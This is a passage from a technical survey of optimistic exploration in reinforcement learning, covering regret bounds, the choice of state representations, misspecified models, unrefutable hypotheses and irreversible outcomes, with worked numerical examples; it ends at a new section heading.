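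*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) reaches this rate without restricting the number of next states, provided that ε is at most 1/(S(1 − γ)). For ten states and γ = 0.99, this allows any ε up to 10, where the highest possible value is 100. When the agent is uncertain about a state-action pair, it gives less weight to the pair's estimated reward and adds a reward for the uncertainty itself. The proof relies on "quasi-optimism", which allows the agent's estimate of the best value to be slightly too low.

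The original argument also holds if the agent slightly underestimates the best value. If its hypothesis puts that value 0.01 too low and nothing contradicts the hypothesis, the agent still earns the predicted value, which is within 0.01 of the best.

In some problems, strict optimism makes the guarantee worse. In an episodic MDP, the agent returns to a starting state after every H steps. If the rewards and probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order √(H³SAK), where K is now the number of episodes. UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, comes within a logarithmic factor of this by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of each state-action pair. To keep every estimate above the truth, the bonus has to include the logarithm of the number of episodes, even for pairs the agent has tried thousands of times.

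*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lets this logarithm shrink as the agent gains experience of a pair. Some estimates may then fall below the true values, but the proof limits how much reward is lost as a result. With enough episodes, the algorithm's expected regret is of order √(H³SAK) with no logarithmic factor, which no earlier method had achieved. For a million episodes, UCBVI's bound is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. Zamir and colleagues attribute this gap to the bonus itself, not just to a loose proof, and cite an earlier result that UCB algorithms for bandits do incur such a factor.

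In a related problem, an adversary may set different losses in each episode while the agent is still learning the transition probabilities. The best earlier bounds exceeded the lower bound by a factor of √S or H³ᐟ². *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. The extra √S arose partly because earlier proofs, like the proof for UCRL2, used the width of a confidence set of transition probabilities to bound the loss from errors in the model. Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm estimates this loss directly and accounts for it when choosing a policy.

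For the average-reward problem that UCRL2 addresses, researchers have replaced the diameter D with a smaller quantity, the bias span B. This is the greatest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward of the best policy. Starting from a distant state may lose little reward, so B can be much smaller than D. The best possible regret is of order √(BSAT), but the first algorithms to reach this rate either required impractical computation or reached it only after an enormous number of steps. According to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026), the only efficient one needed B¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is about 10⁵⁶ for ten states, two actions and B = 10.

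Their own optimistic algorithm, FOCUS, needs about BS³A steps if it is given B in advance and B²S³A if it isn't. In the same example, that is 20,000 and 200,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that an algorithm that isn't given B must in some cases lose more reward early on than one that is.

The regret of FOCUS also depends on how random the MDP is. In a deterministic MDP, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the regret grows at most logarithmically with time. This nearly constant loss is in line with Theorem 29, and it depends on the number of states and actions instead of the number of hypotheses.

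## Does the agent ever need to find the true model?

An agent can learn to behave optimally without finding the true model, and in some problems no agent could find it. Ortner argued for both points in 2016, using a problem in which the agent does not know what the states of its environment are. Other algorithms learn without any model of their observations.

### Choosing what counts as a state

R-MAX and UCRL2 are given the set of states in advance. In Ortner's problem, the agent has only its history and several candidate ways to turn that history into a state. One candidate might treat the latest camera image as the state, and another the last two images. Ortner calls these candidates models, but we call them representations because they specify less than a hypothesis does. A representation determines only which histories count as the same situation, so the agent has to estimate the rewards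 and transition probabilities itself. At least one of the candidates is correct, meaning that it turns the environment into an MDP.

Suppose a light alternates between two steps of red and two steps of blue, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the button that matches the current colour. The current and previous colours form a correct state because they determine the next colour, while the current colour alone does not, since red follows red only half the time, depending on what came before. But an agent that looks only at the current colour still presses the right button every time, so it loses no reward by using the wrong representation.

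The agent may also be unable to find the true model. In Ortner's example with four candidates, described earlier, the agent's first action always leaves one pair that it can never tell apart. This cannot affect its later choices, because the only history that separates the two can no longer occur. Ortner adds that the example is extreme but can easily be made less so. If two representations differ on few enough histories, no statistical test can tell them apart, even when the agent encounters those histories.

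Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor showed in *Model Selection in Markovian Processes* (2013) that an agent can identify the correct representation in the long run under certain conditions. According to Ortner, these conditions rarely hold in applications. The agent must follow one fixed policy that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Each observation must have only one possible predecessor state. The candidate representations must also form a sequence in which each one refines all those before it, such as the last observation, the last two observations and the last three. Ortner's four representations do not form such a sequence. A fixed policy that keeps trying every action also usually has regret that grows in proportion to time.

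### Judging a representation by its rewards

*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) introduces Optimistic Model Selection (OMS), an algorithm that never tests whether a representation is correct.

1. For each remaining representation, treat its states as the states of an MDP, and find the most favourable MDP within the confidence intervals, as UCRL2 does.
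2. Choose the representation with the highest predicted average reward, after subtracting a penalty for complexity.
3. Follow the best policy under that choice, and compare the reward received so far with the prediction.
4. If the reward falls short by more than chance and estimation error could explain in a real MDP, discard the representation. Otherwise, keep it until the run reaches its maximum length or the number of tries of some state-action pair has doubled, then choose again.

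Suppose the agent can push a lever or wait. It gets a reward of 1 when it pushes right after waiting, and 0 otherwise. The best policy alternates, for an average reward of 0.5 per step. One representation has a single state, whatever the agent did before. If the agent has alternated for a long time, every push so far has earned a reward of 1, so this representation predicts that pushing at every step will earn 1 per step. The agent tries this, gets nothing after the first push, and discards the representation once the shortfall is too large to be chance. In the example with the light, the false representation also predicts a reward of 1 per step, but the agent actually receives that reward, so OMS can keep the representation forever.

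Maillard and colleagues reported that the regret of OMS grows only as √T, the rate UCRL2 achieves when it knows the states, and Ortner relied on this result in 2016. Maillard's proof turned out to depend on an earlier proof that contained a mistake. In 2019, Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues recovered the √T rate with a simpler algorithm, UCB-MS, in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. UCB-MS has no complexity penalty, and it discards a representation when the shortfall exceeds what UCRL2 could plausibly lose in a real MDP.

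The proof follows the now familiar pattern. Let ρ* be the best average reward under the correct representation, ρ̃ the average that the agent's current choice predicts, and n the number of steps since the agent made that choice. While the correct representation remains among the candidates, ρ̃ is at least ρ*, so

nρ* − reward received ≤ nρ̃ − reward received ≤ Γ + 1,

where Γ is the largest shortfall that the test allows, and the 1 covers the step on which the test fails. The current choice doesn't have to be correct for this to hold. For |Φ| representations with S states each, A actions and a diameter of D, adding up the shortfalls gives a total regret of order

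D · S · √(|Φ| · A · T),

up to logarithms. An agent with 100 representations to choose from therefore has a bound only ten times as large as an agent that knows the right one. Ortner and colleagues leave open whether even this factor is necessary. UCB-MS also needs an upper limit on the diameter, but it can start with a guess of 1 and double the guess whenever every representation has failed the test.

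### Value functions without a model

An agent can also learn without predicting its observations. The candidates in OLIVE are value functions, which predict only the reward still to come. The policy π_f of a value function f always takes the action for which f predicts the most reward. OLIVE tests f by measuring its error at each step, called the Bellman error. Here is an episode with three steps.

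| Step | Predicted from here | Reward received | Predicted from next step | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The function predicted 10 and the agent received 7. The difference equals the sum of the errors, because the intermediate predictions cancel. Averaged over many episodes, this gives

V_f − V(π_f) = the sum of f's average Bellman errors on the path of π_f,

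where V_f is the total that f predicts at the start and V(π_f) is what its policy really earns. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* points out that most earlier results gave only an upper limit, based on the largest error anywhere. That error might occur in a situation the agent never meets. The equality involves only situations that the agent's own policy reaches.

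If f is also optimistic, V_f is at least the best achievable value V*, so

V* − V(π_f) ≤ V_f − V(π_f) = the sum of the errors on the path.

If the episode in the table is typical, no policy can beat the agent's by more than 3. If f made no errors on the agent's path, the agent's policy would be optimal, whatever f predicted elsewhere. Optimism is essential here too. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, and f predicts 0 for both. If ties go to the first action, the agent receives 0 forever, even though f never makes an error on the agent's path.

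The errors also show where a function is wrong. In the example, OLIVE would pick the second step and delete every function with a large average error at that step on the same path.

### How many different errors there can be

The number of deletion rounds that OLIVE needs depends on the Bellman rank. For each step of the episode, the average Bellman errors form a table with a row for each candidate function and a column for each candidate's policy. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns in any of these tables. In an MDP, it is at most the number of states, because each entry is an average of the function's errors in single states, weighted by how often the policy visits them at that step.

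If OLIVE could measure the errors exactly, all remaining candidates would have zero error on every path OLIVE has used for deletion at this step. If the next candidate has a nonzero error on its own path, that path's column cannot be a combination of the earlier ones, since the candidate's entry in each of those is zero. Every round therefore adds an independent column, so a Bellman rank of M allows at most M rounds for each step. With noisy measurements, a geometric argument gives a similar limit.

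The number of possible observations doesn't enter this count. A robot in a grid of ten cells may never see the same camera image twice, but if the candidate functions depend only on the current image, the Bellman rank is at most ten. For N candidate functions, A actions and episodes of H steps, OLIVE needs about

M²H³A · log N / ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, if the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles this figure. It is still large, however. For M = 10, H = 10, A = 2, ε = 0.1 and a million candidates, it is about 280 million episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

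*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) reduced the number of episodes with an algorithm called GOLF ("Global Optimism based on Local Fitting"). OLIVE collects new episodes for every test, whereas GOLF keeps all its data and maintains a confidence set of value functions. It computes the squared Bellman errors of each function f on all past episodes. These can be large even for a perfect function. If the reward to come is 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, the correct prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. GOLF therefore measures how much better any other function could have predicted the same quantity, which is the reward plus f's own prediction for the next step. It keeps f in the set if the difference is below a threshold β at every step of the episode.

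This comparison requires completeness, an assumption that OLIVE does not need. Completeness means that, for every candidate f, the class also contains the best possible predictor of that quantity. Without it, GOLF cannot determine how much of a squared error is due to chance.

In each episode, GOLF follows the most optimistic function in its confidence set. That function has small errors on all the earlier paths, but the regret depends on its errors on the new one. The Bellman eluder dimension d limits how often the new errors can be large when the earlier ones were small. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, for each policy, some function has a sizeable error under that policy but small errors under all the earlier ones. The regret after K episodes is then at most of order H√(dβK), where β grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With d = 10 and the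 other figures as before, GOLF needs about 1.4 million episodes where OLIVE needed 280 million. The new dimension also covers more problems. A low Bellman rank implies a low Bellman eluder dimension, but Jin and colleagues construct problems where the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 and the Bellman rank is arbitrarily large.

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), Foster, Golowich and colleagues examined what optimism contributes to the estimate itself. Their estimator weights each candidate by how well it fits the data and adds a bonus for a high predicted value, much as Kumar and Becker's reward-biased estimate does. They proved that the bonus makes almost no difference if the agent measures error by a standard symmetric distance between two models' probabilities for everything it might observe. With this distance, the agent has to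 estimate a full model, and its regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

With Bellman errors, the regret bound depends instead on the number of value functions, which may be far smaller, and the bonus can make a large difference. Even in MDPs with two states and two actions, a key factor in the bound is proportional to the episode length H with the bonus but can grow as 2^H without it. For episodes of 20 steps, ignoring constants, this factor is 20 with the bonus and can reach about a million without it.

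### The cost in computing time

OLIVE and GOLF use data efficiently, but they have to search a large class of functions for the most optimistic one. Jin and colleagues note that OLIVE's search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. They also note that GOLF's search is not computationally efficient in general.

When every value function is a weighted sum of known features and the class is complete, an agent cannot simply add a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions, as UCBVI does, because the resulting values are no longer weighted sums of the features. For this case, Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of actions, though its running time grows exponentially with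 that number.

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) allows many actions but requires each action to lead to a predictable next state. The agent becomes optimistic by adding random noise to its estimates, but only in directions the data give no information about. The noise therefore leaves the agent's predictions about its past experience unchanged and makes some of its untested predictions too high.

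This method still relied on a subroutine that searches over all states and actions at once. In *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) removed that requirement by giving up optimism. Their agent first finds a small set of policies whose features span those of every other policy, then uses data from these policies to estimate the rewards and plan. They say it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists when transitions are random and there are many actions.

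### When the task changes

An agent that never finds the true model may do badly on a different task. In the earlier example with three options, Hypothesis 2 gave the correct rewards for B and C but predicted 0.1 for A instead of 0.5. This did no harm while the agent could take C for 0.8. If C becomes unavailable, an agent that still plans with Hypothesis 2 switches to B and receives the predicted 0.2. It loses 0.3 per step forever and never sees evidence against its hypothesis. With γ = 0.9, the best value under Hypothesis 2 is now 2, while the best value in the true environment is 5, so the hypothesis is no longer optimistic.

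An agent that kept all its remaining hypotheses can avoid this loss by ranking them again for the new task. The true environment is still among them and now has the highest value, so the agent takes A. The loss occurs if a designer saves only the hypothesis the agent last used and applies it to the new task.

A false representation can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent with the red and blue light is now rewarded for pressing the button for the next colour. An agent that looks only at the last colour is right half the time, while one that looks at the last two is always right. Ortner compares the learner's attitude to that of the philosopher William James. James held that ideas become true in so far as they help us deal with the rest of our experience, so by his standard the simpler representation was true until the reward changed.

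Value functions are even harder to reuse. OLIVE never uses a function's predictions for actions that the function's own policy would not take, so lowering those predictions would not change how the algorithm runs. Each prediction it does use combines the rewards and the effects of actions into a single number, so the agent cannot substitute new rewards and recalculate.

*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) studies an agent whose rewards may change in every episode while the effects of its actions stay the same. The agent sees only the rewards it receives. The paper's algorithm explores to gain information instead of using optimism, because the optimistic method would need an explicit estimate of the changing rewards. When the rewards stay fixed and the class is complete, the algorithm's regret grows as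 √T, as GOLF's does.

If the rewards change, each candidate must specify how a policy's value depends on them. This takes more information than a single value function contains, but it can take less than a full model. In MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features, the agent needs only the average features that each policy encounters at each step. From these it can calculate the policy's value under any new rewards that are linear in the same features, even if it does not know all the transition probabilities.

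## What if the hypothesis cannot be refuted, or the truth is not among the candidates?

The argument for unrefuted optimism assumes that experience will eventually contradict any hypothesis that predicts too much reward, and that the true environment is among the candidates. If either assumption fails, an agent may pursue a reward that doesn't exist, or settle for less reward than it could have obtained, without ever discovering the mistake.

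### A promise that no data can refute

Ortner gave a simple example of the first failure in 2008. An MDP has two states, and the agent starts in state 1. No action leads from state 1 to state 2, but the agent does not know this. It tries to maximize its long-run average reward, and as far as it knows, state 2 could give the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

Suppose action A gives 0.5 and the agent knows that it leads back to state 1. Action B gives 0.2, and the agent considers every possible probability p that B leads to state 2. If p is above zero, however small, an agent that keeps taking B will eventually reach state 2 and can then stay there. The wait doesn't affect the long-run average, so the predicted average is 1. The optimistic agent therefore keeps taking B. If p is actually zero, it does so forever and loses 0.3 at every step compared with taking A.

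The agent can refute any single hypothesis, but there is always another with a smaller positive p. A hypothesis with success probability p gives n failures in a row a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. With a likelihood threshold of 0.01, the agent discards p = 0.001 after about 4,600 failed tries. At that point, p = 0.0001 still gives the data a probability of 0.63, and it predicts the same average of 1. If the class were finite, the agent would give up after discarding the smallest positive p. Ortner points out that giving an event a positive probability means claiming that it happens somewhere in an infinite series of trials, which no finite series can disprove.

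The central inequality does not protect this agent, because it relies on the plan earning what the hypothesis predicts. Under discounting, the hypothesis only needs to be right about the coming steps, but that is not enough for a long-run average. With p at one in a million, the hypothesis gives a probability of 0.999 to the next 1,000 tries all failing, and they do fail. But it also predicts a long-run average reward of 1, and the agent gets 0.2.

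Ortner compares the agent to chess programs that evaluate a position by counting pieces. In a completely blocked position, such a program calculates an advantage that neither player can use. He also suggests that the example counts against Pascal's wager, since no evidence could refute a positive probability of reaching heaven.

### Three ways out, and one that fails

Discounting solves the problem because the agent can stop trying B without ever learning whether B can lead to state 2. With γ = 0.99, taking A forever is worth 50, and persisting with B is worth more only if p is above about 0.006. After about 760 failed tries, the agent has discarded every hypothesis with p above that threshold, so B is not worth taking under any that remain, and it switches to A. A more patient agent needs more tries, about 770,000 with γ = 0.99999.

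R-MAX avoids the problem because it is told in advance how long the best policy needs for its average reward to settle. If that takes 1,000 steps, the best policy cannot depend on a transition that typically takes a million tries. UCRL2 instead assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. An agent that keeps trying to reach state 2 then gets there and sees what it is really worth.

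An untried action can mislead the agent even in a state it has visited, so ignoring unvisited states is not enough. In Ortner's second example, the agent starts in state 2, where both actions lead to state 1, which it can never leave. After trying one action, the agent can still believe that the other would have kept it in state 2 with the maximum reward, so it spends the rest of its time trying to get back.

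Ortner concludes that no fixed threshold for abandoning optimism works for every MDP. Real transitions can be arbitrarily rare, so "giving up optimism may always happen one step too early". However, an agent that never gives up may waste all its time.

### Algorithms for MDPs with unreachable states

Unreachable states are common in practice. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) give the example of a standard taxi simulation in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. Its states combine every taxi position with every passenger position and destination, but 100 of the 500 combinations can never occur. In experiments on this task, a UCRL algorithm's regret grew in proportion to time.

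Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, stops planning for rare transitions but later includes them again. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching any state it had not already visited, TUCRL plans as if the action could not lead to a new state. This threshold rises with t, so the agent eventually tests the action again. In Ortner's first example, with two states and two actions, these tests take at most about 1,000 of the first million steps. The agent loses 300 in reward on them, while one that never stopped testing would lose 300,000.

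TUCRL's regret grows roughly as √T, with a constant that depends only on the part of the MDP the agent can reach. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a set of states where it can reach any state from any other.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that no algorithm without further knowledge can both find a rare transition in a reasonable time and keep its regret logarithmic when that transition does not exist. Finding a transition with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand tries. If the agent has made only ln t tries by step t, it reaches a thousand tries after e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. If it tries more often, its regret grows faster than logarithmically when the transition does not exist.

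This conflict disappears if the agent knows an upper bound on the bias span, which is the difference that the starting state can make to total reward. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) reports the same pattern for slot machines whose odds depend on a hidden state. Logarithmic regret is possible if the agent knows such a bound, but otherwise regret must grow faster.

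*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) reaches the slower √T rate without such knowledge. Its algorithm limits how much better one state may be than another in the optimistic model. In Ortner's example, p = one in a million yields an average of 1 only if state 2 is worth 800,000 more than state 1. For a run of a million steps, the limit is about 16, so the agent no longer favors this hypothesis. The limit rises with the length of the run and eventually exceeds any real difference. FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, uses a similar limit.

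A learner can also make the opposite mistake and miss a transition that exists. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives an example in which a learner may badly misjudge the average reward achievable from a state for this reason. The learner has n samples of each of A actions in that state, and each action leads out of it with probability 1/(2An), so the chance that no sample leaves the state is about 61 per cent.

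### When the truth is missing

The optimistic argument also works when the true environment is not among the candidates, provided that some remaining hypothesis is at least as favourable as the truth and the agent's own hypothesis is correct along the path the agent follows. The example with options A, B and C, again with a discount factor of 0.9, shows what can happen when the truth is missing.

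| | A | B | C | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Hypothesis 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 |

With only Hypotheses 1 and 2 in the class, the agent tries B and then takes C forever, as before. It acts optimally even though both hypotheses are false.

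If the class contains Hypotheses 1 and 3, the agent again starts with B and discards Hypothesis 1. It then takes A forever and loses 0.3 per step. The agent always chooses the most favourable hypothesis it has, but after the first step none of the remaining hypotheses is as favourable as the truth, and nothing it observes reveals this.

With Hypotheses 1 and 4, the agent tries B and then A, and each try refutes a hypothesis. It then has no hypothesis left to plan with, but it can at least conclude that its class did not contain the truth.

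When outcomes are random, the agent may not get even this warning. If it only compares the likelihoods of the remaining hypotheses, the best-fitting one always passes the test, however badly it fits. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, but the agent's only two hypotheses put the chance of a payment at 0.9 and 0.1. A second option always pays 0.6, as both hypotheses predict. Each success with the first option favours the 0.9 hypothesis by a factor of nine, and each failure favours the 0.1 hypothesis by the same factor. If the agent discards a hypothesis when its likelihood falls below 0.01 times that of the other, it discards one once the numbers of successes and failures differ by three, which takes nine tries on average. Half the time it keeps the 0.9 hypothesis. It then takes the first option forever, expecting an average of 0.9 but getting 0.5, which is less than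 the 0.6 it could get from the second option.

### Adding hypotheses over time

Sunehag and Hutter weaken the assumption that the class contains the true environment by letting the class grow. Their agent starts with finitely many hypotheses from an infinite list and adds the next one whenever its record of disagreements allows. The true environment must be on the list but need not be in the initial class.

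The agent counts the steps at which its current hypotheses disagree by more than ε about the value of its chosen plan. It adds a hypothesis when this count is below a budget N(t), which grows without limit. An agent whose hypotheses often conflict therefore settles those conflicts before it adds more hypotheses.

Theorem 45 covers deterministic environments and an agent that maximises only the next reward. By the usual optimistic argument, once the truth is in the class, the agent can err only when its hypotheses disagree about the reward for its chosen action. The number of errors is therefore at most the number of disagreements plus the time the truth takes to enter the class, which is a constant.

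The share of steps with errors shrinks to zero if the agent also keeps the number of hypotheses it has introduced within the budget N(t), and N(t) grows more slowly than t. A budget of √t allows at most about 1,000 disagreements in a million steps, but if the truth is number 500 on the list, it enters only after about 250,000 steps. A budget of ln t would allow only about 14 disagreements in a million steps, but the truth would not enter until step e⁵⁰⁰. The agent must keep adding hypotheses even after it has the right one, because it usually cannot tell that it does.

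For an agent that looks further ahead, each new hypothesis can also cause errors without a contradiction, because the agent may switch plans before the current one yields its reward. Sunehag and Hutter allow up to two effective horizons of errors per added hypothesis, or about 1,380 steps when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

The result for random environments, Theorem 46, is weaker. It assumes that each candidate gives some probability to everything the truth could produce (a weighted average that includes the truth does this) and that at every history some candidate on the list is optimistic. With probability 1, the number of errors is then again at most the number of disagreements plus a constant, and every candidate eventually enters the class. But Sunehag and Hutter cannot show that the share of errors shrinks to zero, because a new candidate may disagree with the others for a very long time,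 with no known limit, before their predictions merge. They suggest discarding a hypothesis after a fixed number of disagreements and reducing ε as the class grows, but leave the proof to future work.

### Models that are slightly wrong

Researchers call a class misspecified if it does not contain the truth. They have studied misspecification most thoroughly for linear bandits, where the agent knows a few numerical features of each option and assumes that an option's average reward is a weighted sum of them.

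A small error in the model can cause a larger loss. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a proof that regret must in the worst case grow as

d√T + ε√d · T,

where d is the number of features and ε is the largest error of the best model in the class. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the price of the wrong class. With 16 features and a largest error of 0.01, the agent may lose about 0.04 per step forever, ignoring constants. The paper's algorithm does not need to know ε, and its loss depends on the model's average error in the situations that actually arise.

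An algorithm that fully exploits a correct model is especially vulnerable when the model is wrong. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove that any algorithm with the best possible regret when rewards are exactly linear must have regret proportional to time when a few options deviate from linearity. Such an algorithm saves time by inferring the rewards of options it has hardly tried, so it can miss an exceptionally good one.

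Some very inaccurate models do no harm, however. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example in which two options have average rewards of 20 and 3, but the agent assumes that the first is always worth three times as much as the second. If it takes only the first option, it estimates the rewards at 20 and 6.7. The second estimate is far too high but still below 20, so the agent keeps taking the first option, which is the better one. Its hypothesis is correct on-path and as favourable as the truth, since the best average reward is 20 in both.

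The model would also work if the true rewards were 20 and 18, even though every version of it would be off by at least 8.5 on at least one reward and the options differ by only 2. But if the true rewards were 3 and 20, the agent would take the first option, receive the reward of 3 it expected, and estimate the second option's reward at 1. It would lose 17 at every step.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that the optimistic algorithm LinUCB has regret of order √T if the model, fitted to data from any mix of options, always ranks the best option first. They prove the same for an agent that mostly takes the option with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random, so the guarantee does not depend on optimism. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) proposes another favourable condition, under which the model may be more wrong about worse options.

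### Environments that change

The environment can change without violating the assumptions, because a hypothesis may depend on the whole history. For example, the class can include the hypothesis "option A gives 0.5 until step 1,000 and 1 afterwards". But if the class contains only hypotheses in which rewards never change, an agent that has settled on option C for 0.8 never sees A improve, and it loses 0.2 per step from then on.

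Adding every possible change to the class creates a problem much like Ortner's. Suppose that for each step k up to 10,000, the class contains a hypothesis that A improves at step k. At step 1, the agent tries A, gets 0.5 and discards the first of these hypotheses. At step 2, the next hypothesis predicts an equally high reward, so the agent tries A again. If A never improves, the agent takes it 10,000 times in a row and loses 0.3 each time.

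An agent therefore needs some limit on how often the environment changes. Restarting UCRL2, for example, relies on the number of changes being fixed and known.

### An optimistic agent for any environment

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an optimistic agent without assuming that its representation of the environment is correct. The agent reduces its history to one of a fixed number of states. For each state and action, it estimates the discounted future reward and adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the action more often. It also gradually extends its planning horizon, which reaches about 16 steps after a million steps of experience.

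Dong and colleagues' guarantee depends on what they call distortion. Two histories may lead to the same state even though the best achievable value of some action differs between them. The distortion is the largest such difference over all sufficiently long planning horizons. They prove that the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. In some environments, even the best policy that sees only these states falls short by the full distortion, so no method using only these states could reduce the factor of four below one.

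The earlier example of the red and blue light has no distortion, because the value of pressing each button depends only on the current colour. The guarantee therefore applies in full, even though the representation is incorrect.

However, the guarantee often rules nothing out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a distortion of 0.25 or more allows any loss, and differences in value can easily add up to this over a long horizon. In Dong and colleagues' example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and slow service is free, but new customers stay away if any of the last dozen had to wait. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. With a bad reputation, the agent needs about 120 steps to win customers back and earns about $54 less than with a good one, so the distortion is far above 0.25.

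In simulations, the optimistic agent nevertheless learned that fast service earns more, and it approached the best average of $0.50 per step. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service and earned about $0.09 per step. One of them tried fast service on a small fraction of steps, but it would have had to serve a dozen customers quickly in a row to see the benefit.

Dong and colleagues used smoother schedules in these simulations than in their proof. The proof's schedules took much longer to produce good behaviour. They acknowledge that bounds of this kind tend to be very weak. For two states, two actions and no distortion, their bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 10²² steps.

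### Preparing for the worst case

In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis need not describe the whole environment. Each hypothesis, called a law, restricts what may happen without giving probabilities for everything else. Sunehag and Hutter's laws are also partial, but their agent combines them into complete environments. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves the rest unspecified and evaluates each policy by the worst outcome the law allows, as if an adversary knew the policy and controlled everything the law does not fix.

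Suppose a law states that option C always gives a reward of at least 0.6 and option A never gives more than 0.5. An agent that has learned this law takes C and, as long as the law holds, averages at least 0.6, even if the reward above that minimum follows a pattern too complex for any of its hypotheses.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains the theory and examines its results. For some broad classes of laws, including those where the agent can always get from any state to any other, some policies eventually do almost as well as the best worst-case policy under whichever law holds. But the worst case can be a low standard. If, under the only true law in the class, A gives exactly 0.7 and C gives at least 0.6, an agent can take A forever and fully meet the guarantee, even if C really gives 0.8.

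The essay also shows that low regret on every hypothesis in a class does not ensure sensible behaviour outside it. An agent whose hypotheses are all ordinary bandits could take the worse of two actions for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance of 20 alternations in a row is about one in a million, so this rule hardly raises the agent's expected regret. But in an environment that always alternates, the agent takes the worse action forever.

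Laws rule out some of these failures, but not all. Suppose that seeing a 1 also lowers the agent's reward. An adversary with enough control to produce a long alternation could do more harm by producing a 1 every time, so the bad rule does not make the worst case worse. A law that every second observation must be 0 would prevent this and reveal the rule's flaw, but any class of laws leaves out other patterns.

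The essay illustrates the difficulty using the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. The agent expects everything its laws do not cover to go as badly as possible. If it then has more good luck than any of its laws can explain, the guarantees no longer apply, and it might touch the stove.

One proposed solution is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything else. If such a law specifies a fixed period, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can break it. If it covers the agent's whole discounted lifetime, the agent may have to spend much of that lifetime testing it. The essay concludes that the guarantees proved so far for general environments are "pretty weak", though it calls the approach an improvement on theories that require a complete model of the environment.

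## What if a test of the hypothesis does irreversible damage?

An optimistic agent benefits from refuting a false hypothesis only if it can still use what it has learned. It cannot do so if the test destroys it or leaves it in a state where no action yields reward.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with an example from Hutter's earlier work. One of two actions leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to hell, where it gets the minimum forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which.

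Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best possible value is 10 under either of the agent's two hypotheses, so it picks one by its tie-breaking rule and acts on it. If it picks wrongly, it receives 0 and deletes the false hypothesis, leaving only the true one. The agent has done well by the error count. It has made one ε-error, where the general bound allows 46 for ε = 0.1, and it behaves optimally from then on because every policy in hell is worth 0. But its regret grows by 1 at every step. No agent can avoid this risk, and even one that chooses at random ends up in hell half the time.

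In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) made the same point about two definitions of long-run optimality they proposed. An agent that deliberately enters a hell it cannot leave counts as optimal under both, because once it is there, its policy is as good as any other. They thought this problem was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with such states.

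No agent has a good choice in heaven and hell, but an optimistic agent will gamble even when it has a safe alternative. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step, and a button will permanently change this to either 0.6 or 0. Leaving the button alone is worth 5, and pressing it is worth 6 or 0. A Bayesian agent presses only if it gives the good outcome a probability above 5/6. An optimistic agent presses as long as it has not discarded the good hypothesis, however probable the bad one is.

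### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

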